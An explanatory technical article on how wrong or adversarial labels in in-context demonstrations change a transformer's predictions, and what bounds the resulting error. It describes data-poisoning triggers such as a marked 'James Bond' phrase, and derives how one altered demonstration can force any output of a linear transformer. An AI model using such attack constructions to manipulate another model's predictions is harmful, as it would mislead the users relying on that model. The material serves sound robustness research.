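# Corrupted labels in in-context demonstrations: how they change a transformer's prediction and what bounds the error

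## Demonstrations, corrupted labels and how error is counted

In-context learning is the ability of a trained language model to learn a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. A user writes a few labelled inputs, called demonstrations, followed by an unlabelled input, called the query, and the model predicts the query's label. Most research on in-context learning concerns transformers, the neural-network architecture behind today's large language models.

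Some labels may be wrong because annotators make mistakes or because someone who can edit the prompt plants a wrong label on purpose. Theorists have proved that certain transformers still answer correctly when almost half the labels are wrong, and also that one altered demonstration can determine the output of a very similar model. These results can all be true in large part because they use different definitions of corruption and often different measures of error.

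### A prompt with eight reviews

Li, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Mamba Learn In Context with Outliers and Generalize Provably?*, built prompts of eight demonstrations and one query from SST-2, a dataset of film-review sentences with sentiment labels. An invented prompt of the same shape looks like this:

| | Review | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A warm and funny film | positive |
| 2 | The plot drags badly | negative |
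| 3 | Superb acting throughout | positive |
| 4 | I wanted my money back | negative |
| 5 | A joy from start to finish | positive |
| 6 | Dull and far too long | negative |
| 7 | The best film of the year | positive |
| 8 | Clumsy, lifeless dialogue | negative |
| Query | The cast is wonderful | ? |

The right answer for the query is "positive". Changing the label of review 3 to "negative" makes it a corrupted demonstration. The altered line looks like any other, so the model can only compare it with the remaining reviews and what it learned in pretraining.

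Theoretical papers replace the words with vectors and write the prompt as a matrix. Each demonstration is a column with the input vector xᵢ on top and the label yᵢ below it, +1 for positive and −1 for negative. The query's column has a 0 in place of the label. In the model that Li, Lu and colleagues analyse, each clean input is the sum of a relevant pattern, which determines the label, and an irrelevant pattern, which doesn't affect it. For a film review, the relevant pattern would be praise or complaint, and an irrelevant one might be the genre.

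### Attention as a set of weights

A transformer combines the columns of this matrix through attention, which scores how well each demonstration matches the query, then adds up the demonstrations' contents with more weight on the better matches. *In-Context Learning with Transformers* (2024) describes the standard version, softmax attention, as an average whose weights depend on the quality of the match. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the sum of the results, so the weights are positive and add up to one. It can spread the weight widely or put nearly all of it on one demonstration, depending on how far apart the scores are. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, but if training makes all the scores five times larger, the first weight rises above 0.99.

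Linear attention leaves out the softmax step. The weight is then the raw score, perhaps divided by the number of demonstrations, and it can be negative or arbitrarily large. Theorists still regularly use this version because the mathematics is tractable, and *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) uses it for the same reason. A theorem about linear attention does not automatically hold for softmax attention.

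With both softmax and linear attention, the label row of the output is a weighted sum of the demonstrations' labels. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) write the output of a one-layer softmax model as a weighted mean of the labels in *One-Layer Transformer Provably Learns One-Nearest Neighbor In Context*. Frei and Vardi (2024) derive the prediction for linear attention in *Trained Transformer Classifiers Generalize and Exhibit Benign Overfitting In-Context*. Demonstration i has weight xᵢᵀWx/N in that prediction, where xᵢ is the demonstration's vector, x is the query's vector, W is a matrix fixed by training and N is the number of demonstrations.

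### When the prediction reverses

These formulas suggest a simplified model that is good enough for most of the arguments about corrupted labels. Give each demonstration a non-negative weight wᵢ and predict the sign of

S = Σ wᵢyᵢ.

Let z be the correct label of the query, +1 or −1. The margin z·S is positive when the prediction is right and negative when it is wrong. Its absolute value is the distance of the score S from the decision boundary at zero.

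Suppose that every demonstration with nonzero weight has the same correct label as the query. With clean labels, the margin equals the total weight, T. Flipping one label turns a contribution of +wᵢ into −wᵢ, which lowers the margin by 2wᵢ. Flipping a set of labels whose weights sum to C leaves a margin of T − 2C. The prediction reverses once the corrupted demonstrations hold more than half of the total weight (C > T/2). If some correctly labelled demonstrations favour the wrong answer, the clean margin is below T and a smaller C reverses the prediction.

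The number of demonstrations that make up half the weight depends on how evenly attention spreads it. With eight equal weights of 1/8, three wrong labels leave a margin of 1/4, four produce a tie, and five reverse the prediction. If one demonstration instead has weight 0.65 and the other seven have 0.05 each, flipping only the heaviest one's label gives a margin of 1 − 1.3 = −0.3, so the prediction is wrong. Flipping the other seven labels and leaving that one correct gives a margin of +0.3, so the prediction is still right.

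The lopsided case is realistic, since Li, Cao and colleagues proved that gradient descent can train a single softmax layer to copy the label of the one demonstration nearest to the query. Equal weights are best read as an idealisation, because an even vote among a few selected demonstrations is harder to obtain. In *One-Layer Transformers Provably Learn In-Context K-Nearest Neighbor Prediction*, Wu and Cao (2026) proved that, for odd K from 3 up to N − 2, no single softmax layer of the kind they study can always return the majority label of the K nearest demonstrations in one step. Their model does this by first generating K − 1 intermediate outputs.

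Linear attention permits negative weights. In Frei and Vardi's setting, the inputs of one class cluster around a vector μ and those of the other class around −μ. When the query is positive, a negative review therefore tends to get a negative weight, which multiplied by its label of −1 adds to the score for the right answer. All eight reviews in the table can thus support "positive". Flipping a label still changes S by twice the absolute value of its weight, so the reversal condition holds with |wᵢ| in place of wᵢ.

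### Kinds of corruption

Random flips are the mildest kind of corruption. Frei and Vardi flip each label independently with probability p, below one half. With eight equal weights and p = 0.2, five or more labels are flipped in about 1% of prompts, and exactly four are flipped, producing a tie, in another 5%. With the same p and the lopsided weights above, the prediction is wrong whenever the heavy demonstration's label is flipped, which happens 20% of the time.

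An adversary who chooses which labels to flip needs five flips out of eight to reverse the prediction under equal weights, but only one under the lopsided weights. We can therefore infer little about chosen flips from a guarantee for random ones, unless the guarantee also limits how much weight a single demonstration can have.

Corruption can also give every demonstration the same target label. Setting all eight reviews to "negative" makes four labels wrong, the same number as coin-toss labels would on average, but the two kinds of corruption affect real models very differently. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave six language models of 0.8 to 8 billion parameters eight demonstrations that all had the label opposite to the right answer. Accuracy fell to 12% or less, compared with 51–86% with balanced labels. Min and colleagues had earlier found that random labels barely hurt accuracy.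 The weighted sum reproduces the collapse, since eight labels of −1 give S = −T for any non-negative weights. It does not reproduce the random-label result, because a weighted vote of random labels should be wrong about half the time. Something other than the labels in the prompt must affect the prediction in that case, and the obvious candidate is the model's prior, which is what it would predict for the query from pretraining alone.

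In marked corruption, the corrupted demonstrations contain a recognisable feature. In an example that Li, Lu and colleagues take from work on data poisoning, an attacker inserts the phrase "James Bond" into some reviews and labels them all "positive", whatever their sentiment. Their theory represents the phrase as an extra vector added to the input and allows the labels of marked demonstrations to follow any rule. In their experiments, they flipped the label, assigned a single target label or chose the label at random. The query never contains the mark. Unlike a bare flip, a mark could be learned by a model, which can then push the weight of the marked demonstrations towards zero.

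*Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues, 2024) studies regression, where a label can be any real number and an attacker can set it to any value. There is then no limit on how far one demonstration can shift the weighted sum. For example, if eight demonstrations each have weight 1/8 and label +1, changing one label to −8 makes the sum 7/8 − 1 = −1/8, which reverses its sign. The half-the-weight condition holds only because a binary label cannot exceed 1 in size.

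Anwar and colleagues call this a label-attack. In a feature-attack, the adversary changes the input but not the label, and in a joint-attack, the adversary changes both. A feature-attack works by changing the attention weights. For example, rewriting review 2 to closely resemble the query, while keeping its label "negative", could shift attention to a label that is wrong for the query. Under softmax, a single weight can't exceed 1, but that is still enough to decide the answer. Under linear attention, it can grow without limit. Counting wrong labels doesn't detect a feature-attack because the labels stay the same.

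### Zero-one error and hinge loss

The natural measure for classification is zero-one error, the probability that the predicted class is wrong. It counts narrow and large mistakes equally. If F is the model's score, Li, Lu and colleagues count an error whenever z·F is below zero, and average over tasks and prompts. This average can be small even if the model always fails on a few rare prompts.

Zero-one error jumps from 0 to 1 at the boundary and is flat everywhere else, so gradient descent cannot minimise it directly. Many of the papers train on hinge loss instead:

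hinge loss = max(0, 1 − z·F).

It is zero when the margin is at least 1 and grows steadily as the margin shrinks. For the eight equal weights, with F = S, the two measures compare as follows:

| Wrong labels | Margin | Hinge loss | Zero-one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 (tie) |
| 5 | −0.25 | 1.25 | 1 |

Hinge loss is always at least as large as zero-one error. When the prediction is wrong, z·F is negative, so 1 − z·F is greater than 1, while the zero-one error is 1. When the prediction is right, the zero-one error is 0, and hinge loss cannot be negative. Because the inequality holds for every prediction, it also holds on average, so an expected hinge loss of 0.05 means that at most 5% of predictions are wrong. Livni (2017), in *Surrogate Loss functions & Rademacher Complexity*, gives the general form of this argument for any loss that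 is never less than zero-one error.

A correct prediction can still have a positive hinge loss. With three wrong labels, the prediction is correct but the hinge loss is 0.75. Multiplying every score by four would bring that loss to zero without changing any prediction. *How Do Nonlinear Transformers Learn and Generalize in In-Context Learning?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) bounds the expected hinge loss of a softmax transformer, which also bounds its zero-one error. However, a large hinge loss would not mean that a model misclassifies often.

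### Which label counts as correct

An error is a prediction that differs from a reference label, and papers use different reference labels. Frei and Vardi's main bound compares the prediction with a test label that may itself be flipped with probability p. A model that always predicts the clean label is then counted as wrong a fraction p of the time, which is why p appears as an added term in their bound. They use clean test examples to assess benign overfitting, where a model fits its wrong labels and still classifies new inputs well.

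Converting between the two is simple when the flip of the test label is independent of the prediction. If e is the error against the clean label, the error against the noisy one is

e(1 − p) + (1 − e)p = p + e(1 − 2p).

Chandrupatla, Bangayan and Leng (2026), in *Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers*, tested Frei and Vardi's setting with both clean and noisy query labels. With 20% of the demonstrations' labels flipped, accuracy reached 1.0 on clean query labels. With the same noise on the query labels, accuracy could not exceed 0.8, and it reached that maximum in a run with well-separated classes. Scoring against noisy labels also makes differences in accuracy smaller. At 30% noise, two of their configurations reached accuracies of 0.68 and 0.63, which the conversion formula translates to clean-label errors of 5% and 17.5%.

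*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) separates label randomisation, where the original answer still counts as correct, from label flipping, which changes the task. In label flipping, the labels change by a consistent rule that the model should follow. A model that ignored the demonstrations' labels could do well on the first test but would fail the second. Anwar and colleagues report two errors for each attack, the prediction's distance from the true value and its distance from the attacker's target. The first can be large even when the attack fails to move the prediction close to the target.

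### The symbols α and φ

From here on, the corrupted fraction α is the share of demonstrations in the prompt that are corrupted. Published papers use α for several unrelated quantities. The pattern share φ is the share of demonstrations with the same relevant pattern as the query.

| Work | What α means there | Symbol for corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Li, Lu and colleagues | share of marked demonstrations in the test prompt | α |
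| Li, Wang and colleagues | combined share of the two patterns that decide the task | none |
| Frei and Vardi | step size of gradient descent | p |
| Chandrupatla and colleagues | range of the inputs in a side experiment | ε |
| Wu and Cao | scale factor inside the attention matrix | none |

The first two rows are the easiest to confuse, because the papers share several authors and use similar data models. A larger α makes the task harder in the 2026 paper and easier in the 2024 one. In the 2024 training prompts, each of the two deciding patterns appears with probability α/2, so φ = α/2 there. The 2026 paper's α also includes marked demonstrations whose labels happen to be right, so under the coin-toss rule with α = 0.6, only about 30% of the demonstrations in the prompt have wrong labels.

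Even the eight-review prompt needs both φ and α to describe it. Four of its reviews express praise, as the query does, so φ = 1/2. Li, Wang and colleagues proved that their trained softmax model puts almost all its attention on demonstrations that match the query, which here would mean a weight of about 1/4 on each of reviews 1, 3, 5 and 7. Flipping two of those four labels produces a tie at α = 1/4, and flipping a third reverses the prediction at α = 3/8. Flipping the labels of all four complaints instead gives α = 1/2 but hardly changes the score.

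## The case that a trained transformer takes a vote and tolerates almost half wrong labels

When attention spreads over many demonstrations, a minority of wrong labels cannot outweigh the correct ones. Two theorems guarantee this for trained linear transformers. Frei and Vardi proved one for a model pretrained only on clean labels, and Li, Lu and colleagues proved the other for a model pretrained on prompts with marked corruption. Both theorems cover any fraction of wrong labels below one half, but they require longer prompts as the fraction approaches one half.

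### How many votes are enough

Consider n demonstrations of equal weight, each of which supports the right answer if its label is correct. Let each label be wrong with probability α, independently of the others. The share of wrong labels in one particular prompt, written α̂, then varies around α, and the vote fails if α̂ reaches one half. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent variables strays from its expected value, gives

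P(α̂ ≥ 1/2) ≤ exp(−2n(1/2 − α)²).

The exponent contains the squared distance between α and one half, so halving that distance quadruples the number of demonstrations needed for the same guarantee. Bringing the bound down to 1% takes 26 demonstrations at α = 0.2 and 231 at α = 0.4. The bound is loose for short prompts. With eight demonstrations and α = 0.2, it gives 24%, while the exact probability of a tie or a wrong majority is about 6%.

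Unequal weights reduce the effective number of votes. If the weights wᵢ are non-negative and add up to one, the same inequality gives exp(−(1 − 2α)²/(2Σwᵢ²)), so 1/Σwᵢ² replaces n. Eight equal weights count as eight votes, but one weight of 0.65 and seven of 0.05 count as only about 2.3. Adding demonstrations therefore helps little if most of the attention stays on one of them.

The errors must also be independent. Suppose one annotator labels each whole prompt and swaps the two classes in 40% of prompts. Each label is then wrong with probability 0.4, but the vote fails in 40% of prompts, however long they are.

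### Frei and Vardi's model

Frei and Vardi give each task its own vector μ, picked at random from a sphere of radius R in d dimensions. The two classes form clusters around μ and −μ with Gaussian noise, so R sets how far apart the clusters are. The model has to infer μ from the demonstrations.

For a prompt with M demonstrations, the model's score for the query x is

ŷ = μ̂ᵀWx, where μ̂ = (1/M) Σ yᵢxᵢ.

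Multiplying each input by its label flips the negative cluster onto the positive one, so μ̂ estimates μ. The matrix W comes from pretraining and is the same for every task. A linear classifier would give the same score after one step of gradient descent from zero, with the step transformed by W. Frei and Vardi get this formula by fixing some blocks of the attention matrices before training, which makes the training problem convex.

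Pretraining uses B tasks, each with N demonstrations and a query, all correctly labeled. As gradient descent continues, the direction of W converges to that of the max-margin solution, the smallest matrix that gives every pretraining query a margin of at least 1. Frei and Vardi's estimates of its size suggest that W behaves much like a multiple of the identity matrix. The score is then close to a plain inner product between μ̂ and the query.

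They introduce wrong labels only at test time, flipping each label with probability α (p in their notation). The test clusters can also be closer together than in pretraining, with a radius R̃ smaller than R.

### The error bound, term by term

Their Theorem 4.1 applies to any fixed α below one half. It assumes that the pretraining clusters are well separated, with R well above √d when the noise has unit variance in every direction. With high probability over the pretraining data, the chance that the prediction differs from the test label is then at most

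α + 2exp(−cM) + 2exp(−cρ√d) + 4exp(−cρR̃) + 2exp(−cρ√M·R̃²/√d).

Here c is a positive constant that depends on the distance between α and one half. The factor ρ equals min(B/d, 1) divided by a squared logarithm, so it rises with the number of pretraining tasks until there are about as many tasks as dimensions.

| Term | Source of the error | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| α | a flip of the test label itself | nothing in the prompt or in pretraining |
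| 2exp(−cM) | an unlucky prompt with too many flips | more demonstrations |
| 2exp(−cρ√d) | a weak response of W to the new task's direction | more dimensions, more pretraining tasks |
| 4exp(−cρR̃) | noise in the query | wider separation, more pretraining tasks |
| 2exp(−cρ√M·R̃²/√d) | noise left over in μ̂ | more demonstrations, wider separation, more pretraining tasks |

The proof adds α only to account for flips of the test label, which makes the bound look much weaker than it is. The other terms together bound the error against the clean label. With α = 0.45, a long prompt and well-separated clusters, the full bound is slightly above 0.45, although the model answers almost every query correctly.

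Without flips, the first two terms disappear, and a single demonstration can be enough if R̃ is at least about d^(1/4). One demonstration is never enough when labels can be flipped, because its label may be wrong. Frei and Vardi also show that a longer prompt can make up for weak separation. If M is large enough, R̃ can be close to constant size, far below the √d that pretraining requires.

About √d pretraining tasks are enough when the test prompt is long and the signal is strong, and in the unit-variance case each task needs only one demonstration. The model tolerates wrong labels at test time even though pretraining included none, because averaging the demonstrations is already the right procedure for clean data.

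### Why the signal shrinks by 1 − 2α

For a clean demonstration, yᵢxᵢ equals μ plus noise. Flipping the label changes the sign, which gives −μ plus noise. If a share α̂ of the labels in the prompt is wrong, the average is

μ̂ = (1 − α̂)μ − α̂μ + noise = (1 − 2α̂)μ + noise.

Flips therefore shorten the estimate of μ without changing its direction. Only the sign of the score matters, so the shortening would be harmless without noise. But the noise in μ̂ is typically 1/√M per coordinate however many labels are flipped, because Gaussian noise is symmetric. With 40% wrong labels, the signal is one fifth of its clean size, and with 49% it is one fiftieth.

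If W is exactly the identity, the ratio of the signal to the noise left over from averaging is (1 − 2α)√M·R̃²/√d. Keeping this ratio at its value with clean labels requires 1/(1 − 2α)² times as many demonstrations, which is 25 times as many at α = 0.4 and 2,500 times as many at α = 0.49. Hoeffding's bound gives the same dependence on α, since 1 − 2α is twice the distance between α and one half.

In Frei and Vardi's theorem, the constant c includes the effect of needing a longer prompt as the share of flipped labels nears one half. They treat the distance to one half as fixed, so the theorem covers 45% or 49% flipped labels but doesn't specify how long a prompt either would need.

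Chandrupatla and colleagues tested this predictor with 20 demonstrations per prompt, few enough that chance can make half or more of the labels wrong. At a 20% flip rate, this should happen in only about 0.3% of prompts. At 40%, the highest rate they tested, it should happen in 24% of prompts, so an average over 20 labels cannot be reliable even though the flip rate is below one half.

### Benign overfitting in-context

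Frei and Vardi also prove that the same model can show benign overfitting in-context. They test for this by presenting a demonstration's input again as the query. The model overfits if it returns the label in the prompt for every demonstration, including those with flipped labels. The overfitting is benign if the error on fresh inputs still stays close to the unavoidable α.

They illustrate this with a prompt that lists countries and their capitals, with some mistakes. A model with this property would repeat the wrong capital for a country on the list but give the right capital for a country not on the list.

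The reason is that an input matches itself far better than it matches anything else. Take W as the identity again and let the query be a copy of demonstration k. Multiplied by M and by the label y_k, the score is

‖x_k‖² + Σ (yᵢxᵢ)ᵀ(y_k x_k), with the sum running over all i other than k.

The squared length ‖x_k‖² is about d + R̃² and always pushes the prediction towards the label given to x_k in the prompt. If that label is wrong, the other demonstrations push towards the correct one with a combined strength of about (1 − 2α)M·R̃². The transformer predicts the wrong label when d is much larger than M·R̃². A new input has no copy in the prompt, so the vote of all the demonstrations determines its prediction.

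Benign overfitting therefore needs clusters that are neither too close nor too far apart. Classifying new inputs correctly requires √M·R̃² to be much larger than √d, and reproducing the wrong labels requires M·R̃² to be much smaller than d. For a fixed number of demonstrations, Frei and Vardi's Theorem 4.2 proves both behaviors when R̃ = d^β with β between 1/4 and 1/2 and d is large. The theorem assumes that the noise has equal variance in all directions and that there are enough demonstrations to make a majority of flipped labels unlikely.

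A worked example shows the three possible outcomes when d = 10,000, M = 25, five labels are flipped and W is the identity. The middle column gives the expected score in favour of the wrong label when a demonstration with a flipped label is reused as the query. The last column gives the approximate error on new inputs, measured against clean labels.

| R̃ | Score for the wrong label | Error on new inputs |
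|---|---|---|
| 3 | +9,865 | 39% |
| 10 | +8,500 | 0.2% |
| 30 | −3,500 | almost 0 |

At R̃ = 3, the model reproduces the wrong labels and does little better than chance on new inputs. At R̃ = 10, it still reproduces the wrong labels but classifies new inputs almost perfectly. At R̃ = 30, the clusters are so distinct that the other demonstrations outweigh the flipped label. Frei and Vardi found the same progression in models trained for 300 steps of gradient descent, so the progression does not depend on the infinite training time the theorems assume.

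Testing a model on the examples in its prompt is therefore a poor way to tell whether wrong labels have hurt its predictions elsewhere. In the middle regime, it would get every corrupted demonstration wrong and still be right about nearly everything else.

### The prompt length required near one half

Li, Lu and colleagues' Theorem 4 gives the dependence on α explicitly. Their model is also a single layer of linear attention, but they pretrain it with hinge loss on prompts in which some demonstrations contain a mark and have random labels. Frei and Vardi had left open the question of pretraining on noisy labels, because the max-margin problem their proof relies on may then have no solution.

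At test time, each demonstration contains a mark with probability α. The proof handles the most harmful labelling rule, which is to flip the label of every marked demonstration. The theorem guarantees a zero-one error of at most ε if α is below 1/2 and the number of demonstrations is at least of order

max{1/(1 − α), α/(0.5 − α)²} · log M₁,

where M₁ is the number of relevant patterns in the data model. The factor 1/(1 − α) grows slowly and stays below 2 in this range. It reflects the need for enough unmarked demonstrations. The factor α/(0.5 − α)² is the price of a close vote, and it grows without limit.

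| α | 1/(1 − α) | α/(0.5 − α)² | Equal votes for a 1% Hoeffding bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 15 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 40 | 231 |
| 0.45 | 1.8 | 180 | 922 |
| 0.49 | 2.0 | 4,900 | 23,026 |

The theorem leaves its constants unspecified, so its two factors show how the required prompt length grows, but not how long a prompt must be. Going from 40% to 49% corruption multiplies the α/(0.5 − α)² factor by more than 120. The "almost half" claim holds for very long prompts, but a prompt with a few dozen demonstrations is much shorter than that.

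The proof is essentially a vote count in which only demonstrations that share the query's relevant pattern take part. These make up about half the prompt, so the answer reverses when flipped matching demonstrations exceed a quarter of it. Their expected share is α/2. For α between 1/4 and 1/2, the Chernoff bound, a relative of Hoeffding's inequality, limits the probability of exceeding a quarter to

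exp(−l(0.5 − α)²/(6α))

in a prompt of l demonstrations. Setting this equal to ε gives a length of 6·α/(0.5 − α)²·log(1/ε), which contains the factor from the theorem. At α = 0.4 and ε = 0.01, the result is about 1,100 demonstrations. The printed proof multiplies by α in the exponent where it should divide, but the slip does not affect the final condition.

The last line of the proof also has log(1/ε) where the theorem has log M₁. The two agree up to a constant factor if ε is a fixed power of 1/M₁. But for a given number of patterns, a smaller target error requires a longer prompt, which the statement of the theorem does not show.

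The marks in the test prompt must also be combinations of those in pretraining, with coefficients that add up to a positive number, though they may contain new components unrelated to any pattern. Their size must stay below a limit so that the model still matches demonstrations to the query by their relevant patterns. The theorem does not cover an attacker who chooses which demonstrations to corrupt, because marks are assigned to demonstrations at random.

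Both theorems give sufficient conditions for one-layer models, so a model may still do well when the conditions fail. Li, Lu and colleagues note that they compare architectures by such conditions. If corruption flips every label it affects, a plain vote still cannot tolerate corruption of more than half the labels, because the wrong labels are then in the majority. Models with a gate that suppresses marked demonstrations can exceed this limit.

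Work on deeper linear transformers is less complete. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that a linear transformer with enough layers can approach the robust Bayes error on every task as the number of demonstrations grows. The robust Bayes error is the lowest error any classifier can achieve under attack. More complex data require more layers. The theorem establishes that suitable weights exist but does not guarantee that training finds them.

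### Linear transformers under three labelling rules

Li, Lu and colleagues pretrained one-layer linear transformers with marks in 60% of the demonstrations, then tested them on synthetic prompts of 20 demonstrations. The error was large once α exceeded one half, whether the marked demonstrations had flipped, targeted or random labels.

The vote explains this threshold best for flipped labels. When the marked demonstrations all get a single target label instead, the damage depends on the query. If the target is the right answer, the marked demonstrations that match the query are all correct. Otherwise they are all wrong, and the threshold is again one half.

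With coin-toss labels, by contrast, only about half of the marked demonstrations are wrong, so the correct labels should keep their majority in a long prompt even at α = 0.8. A prompt of 20 demonstrations is too short to ensure this. About ten of them match the query, and at α = 0.8 about two of those ten are clean. If the other eight have random labels, a plain vote is wrong 14% of the time and tied another 22%. The errors at α above one half in this condition may therefore come from the short prompts rather than from a limit at one half.

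Additional experiments with three layers of linear attention show a gradual decline. With marked demonstrations at random positions, accuracy was as follows:

| α | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 96.5% |
| 0.5 | 94.1% |
| 0.6 | 90.7% |
| 0.7 | 81.0% |
| 0.8 | 67.8% |

If the corrupted labels were consistently flipped, a plain vote's accuracy would fall below 50% as soon as α passed one half. These figures look more like the effect of random labels, or of a model that does something better than a plain vote. Adding attention heads made little difference. At α = 0.5, accuracy was 94.1% with one head, 95.1% with two and 90.9% with four.

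### Averaging in deeper softmax models

Averaging also appears in models closer to ordinary transformers. In *Symmetry Reveals Layerwise Dynamics*, Lutz, Haris and colleagues (2026) trained five-layer softmax transformers to sort points into three classes from 64 demonstrations. In one experiment they changed each label, with probability 0.3, to one of the two wrong classes at random. The transformers' accuracy was comparable to that of logistic regression and a linear support vector machine, two standard classifiers fitted separately to each prompt. This result shows only that the transformers tolerated wrong labels about as well as conventional methods do.

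They also worked out how the models reach their answers. The order of the input coordinates and the names of the classes should not matter in this task, so they shuffled both at random inside every layer during training and undid the shuffle afterwards. The weights then settled into a pattern simple enough to write as a formula. Each layer computes attention weights from how similar the inputs are and how well their labels agree, then uses them to add a weighted average of the demonstrations to each input and label. Over several layers, points of the same class move closer together and the query moves towards one of the groups.

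Lutz and colleagues found the same structure in the weights of models they trained on the noisy prompts. They attribute the robustness to averaging, in which correctly labelled points of a class reinforce one another while random errors spread over the other classes and mostly cancel. This explanation fits the data, but they do not prove it for noisy labels. Their formal result on how the layers amplify the right answer assumes that the classes start out well separated.

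A 30% error rate is also easier to tolerate with the three classes here than with two. Of the points in each class, 70% keep the right label and about 15% get each wrong one, so the right label leads by about 55 percentage points. With two classes, the lead would be 40. If errors always spread evenly over the wrong classes, a vote among three classes could in principle pick the right label at any error rate below two thirds.

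Whether a model averages at all can depend on its depth. In *Learning to grok*, He, Doshi and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on modular arithmetic, where the label of a pair (x, y) is the remainder of ax + by after division by 29. The coefficients a and b change from task to task, and the model has to infer them from up to 32 demonstrations. After training, He and colleagues corrupted labels at random positions in the prompt. A four-block transformer tolerated about 40% wrong labels when the prompt was long, while a two-block one failed easily.

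The two models solve the task differently. The smaller one finds a demonstration whose input is a multiple of the query and rescales its label. For example, if a = b = 6, the pair (2, 3) has the label 1, so the query (4, 6), which is twice that pair, has the label 2. This works with clean labels, but changing the demonstration's label from 1 to 5 changes the answer to 10, whatever the rest of the prompt contains.

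The larger model uses the same shortcut when it has only a few demonstrations, but combines several when it has more. In long prompts, a single wrong label had no effect, which He and colleagues take as a hint that the model computes a weighted average. Their 40% figure is not directly comparable with 40% in a two-class task, because a wrong label can take any of 28 values, so random errors rarely agree. The contrast between the two models is more informative than the figure, since both faced the same kind of corruption and only the one that combined demonstrations withstood it.

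## The case that one altered demonstration is enough

A vote withstands a minority of wrong labels only if no single demonstration has much more influence than the rest. This condition fails in linear regression, where labels and inputs can be any size. Anwar and colleagues proved that, in this setting, an attacker who replaces one demonstration can make a trained linear transformer output any chosen number.

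### Two ways to force the output

Each task in their setting has a hidden vector w, and every input xᵢ has the label wᵀxᵢ, without noise. The coordinates of w and of the inputs are independent Gaussian variables with unit variance. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2024), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, had already worked out what a one-layer linear transformer learns from such tasks. Its prediction for a query x from M demonstrations is

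ŷ = (1/M) Σ yᵢxᵢᵀWx.

Frei and Vardi's classifier computes the same score and then takes its sign.

Theorem 4.1 of Anwar and colleagues shows that an attacker can make the prediction equal any target value by replacing one demonstration. If the replacement input comes from the same distribution as the clean ones, the attacker can do this by choosing only the label. If the label is fixed at any number except zero, the attacker can do it by choosing the input. Both results hold with probability 1 and at every stage of training. The attacker can replace any one of the demonstrations, because this model has no information about their order.

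To derive the first half, call the replacement (x′, y′) and write A for the sum of yᵢxᵢᵀWx over the unaltered demonstrations. The prediction becomes

ŷ = (y′·x′ᵀWx + A)/M.

Setting this equal to a target t and solving for the label gives

y′ = (Mt − A)/(x′ᵀWx).

The division fails only if x′ᵀWx is exactly zero, which has probability zero for Gaussian inputs. For the second half, the attacker points the input along Wx and scales it to the right length:

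x′ = Wx·(Mt − A)/(y′‖Wx‖²).

By the same formula, an attacker who controls the input can do more than the theorem states. If the attacker chooses x′ so that y′x′ and the unaltered products yᵢxᵢ add up to Mu, for some vector u, the prediction is uᵀWx for every query x. One demonstration then replaces the whole learned function, and the attacker doesn't need to know the query. Changing only a label is weaker because it moves the average of the products yᵢxᵢ along a single direction.

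Ordinary least squares, the standard method for fitting a linear model, has the same weakness. *On efficient robust regression with subquadratic samples* (2026) notes that even a small fraction of outliers in the labels or the inputs can bias the fit arbitrarily. Anwar and colleagues give the same explanation for the linear transformer, which cannot identify and remove outliers in the prompt.

### Ten demonstrations in one dimension

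With W = 1, a query at x = 1 and ten demonstrations that all have input 1 and label 2, the prediction is the average label, 2. To force a prediction of −2, the ten labels must add up to −20. The nine unaltered labels add up to 18, so the tenth must be −38. An attacker who has to keep the label at 2 can instead change the input from 1 to −19, since 2·(−19) + 18 is also −20.

Suppose instead that labels can only be +1 or −1, and that all ten are +1. Flipping one label lowers the average from 1 to 0.8, so the predicted class stays the same. The model and the number of demonstrations are the same as in the first case, where one demonstration was enough to change the class only because its label could be 19 times as large as the others.

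Restricting the labels to ±1 does not protect the model if the inputs are unbounded. If one demonstration keeps its label of +1 but its input moves to −19, the average becomes (9 − 19)/10 = −1, and the prediction reverses. The second half of the theorem holds for any nonzero label, so it also applies to classification.

### The largest change within limits

Suppose that no label exceeds B in size and no demonstration's input is longer than r. Each product yᵢxᵢᵀWx then lies between −Br‖Wx‖ and +Br‖Wx‖, so replacing one demonstration changes the prediction by at most

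2Br‖Wx‖/M.

In the example with labels of ±1 and inputs of length 1, this limit is 0.2, which equals the drop from 1 to 0.8. Replacing k demonstrations can change the prediction by k times as much. The limit therefore depends on the corrupted fraction α = k/M, and a single alteration matters less as the prompt gets longer.

Even so, a rewritten input can do far more damage than a flipped label. Take the earlier example of Frei and Vardi's classifier with 10,000 dimensions, 25 demonstrations and R̃ = 10, this time starting from clean labels. A clean input has a length of about 100, but on average only 10 of that lies along μ, the direction that separates the classes. The rest is noise. An attacker who knows μ can write an input of length 100 that points entirely along −μ and label it "positive". It is no longer than a clean input, yet it cancels the signal of ten clean demonstrations. The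 approximate error on new queries is then as follows:

| Altered demonstrations out of 25 | Labels flipped | Inputs rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 2 | below 0.1% | 27% |
| 3 | below 0.1% | 95% |

Altering one demonstration is not enough here, but altering three (α = 0.12) is. In general, the signal along μ vanishes when α reaches R̃/(R̃ + r), which is about 9% in this example. This threshold equals one half only if an altered input can carry no more signal than a clean one. We can therefore infer little about altered inputs, even ones of limited length, from the fact that the model tolerates almost half the labels being wrong.

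Softmax attention needs a different calculation because its weights depend exponentially on the scores. If all scores lie between −s and s, any one of M demonstrations has a weight of at most 1/(1 + (M − 1)e^(−2s)). With 40 demonstrations, this bound is 16% for s = 1 but 91% for s = 3. So a longer prompt gives little protection to a softmax model that produces widely spread scores, even if its inputs are bounded.

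### Attacks on GPT-2-style transformers

Anwar and colleagues also trained transformers with the architecture of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on the same regression tasks, without any text. These models have softmax attention and several layers. The main model had eight layers and about 6.4 million parameters. Inputs had 20 dimensions, and prompts had 40 demonstrations.

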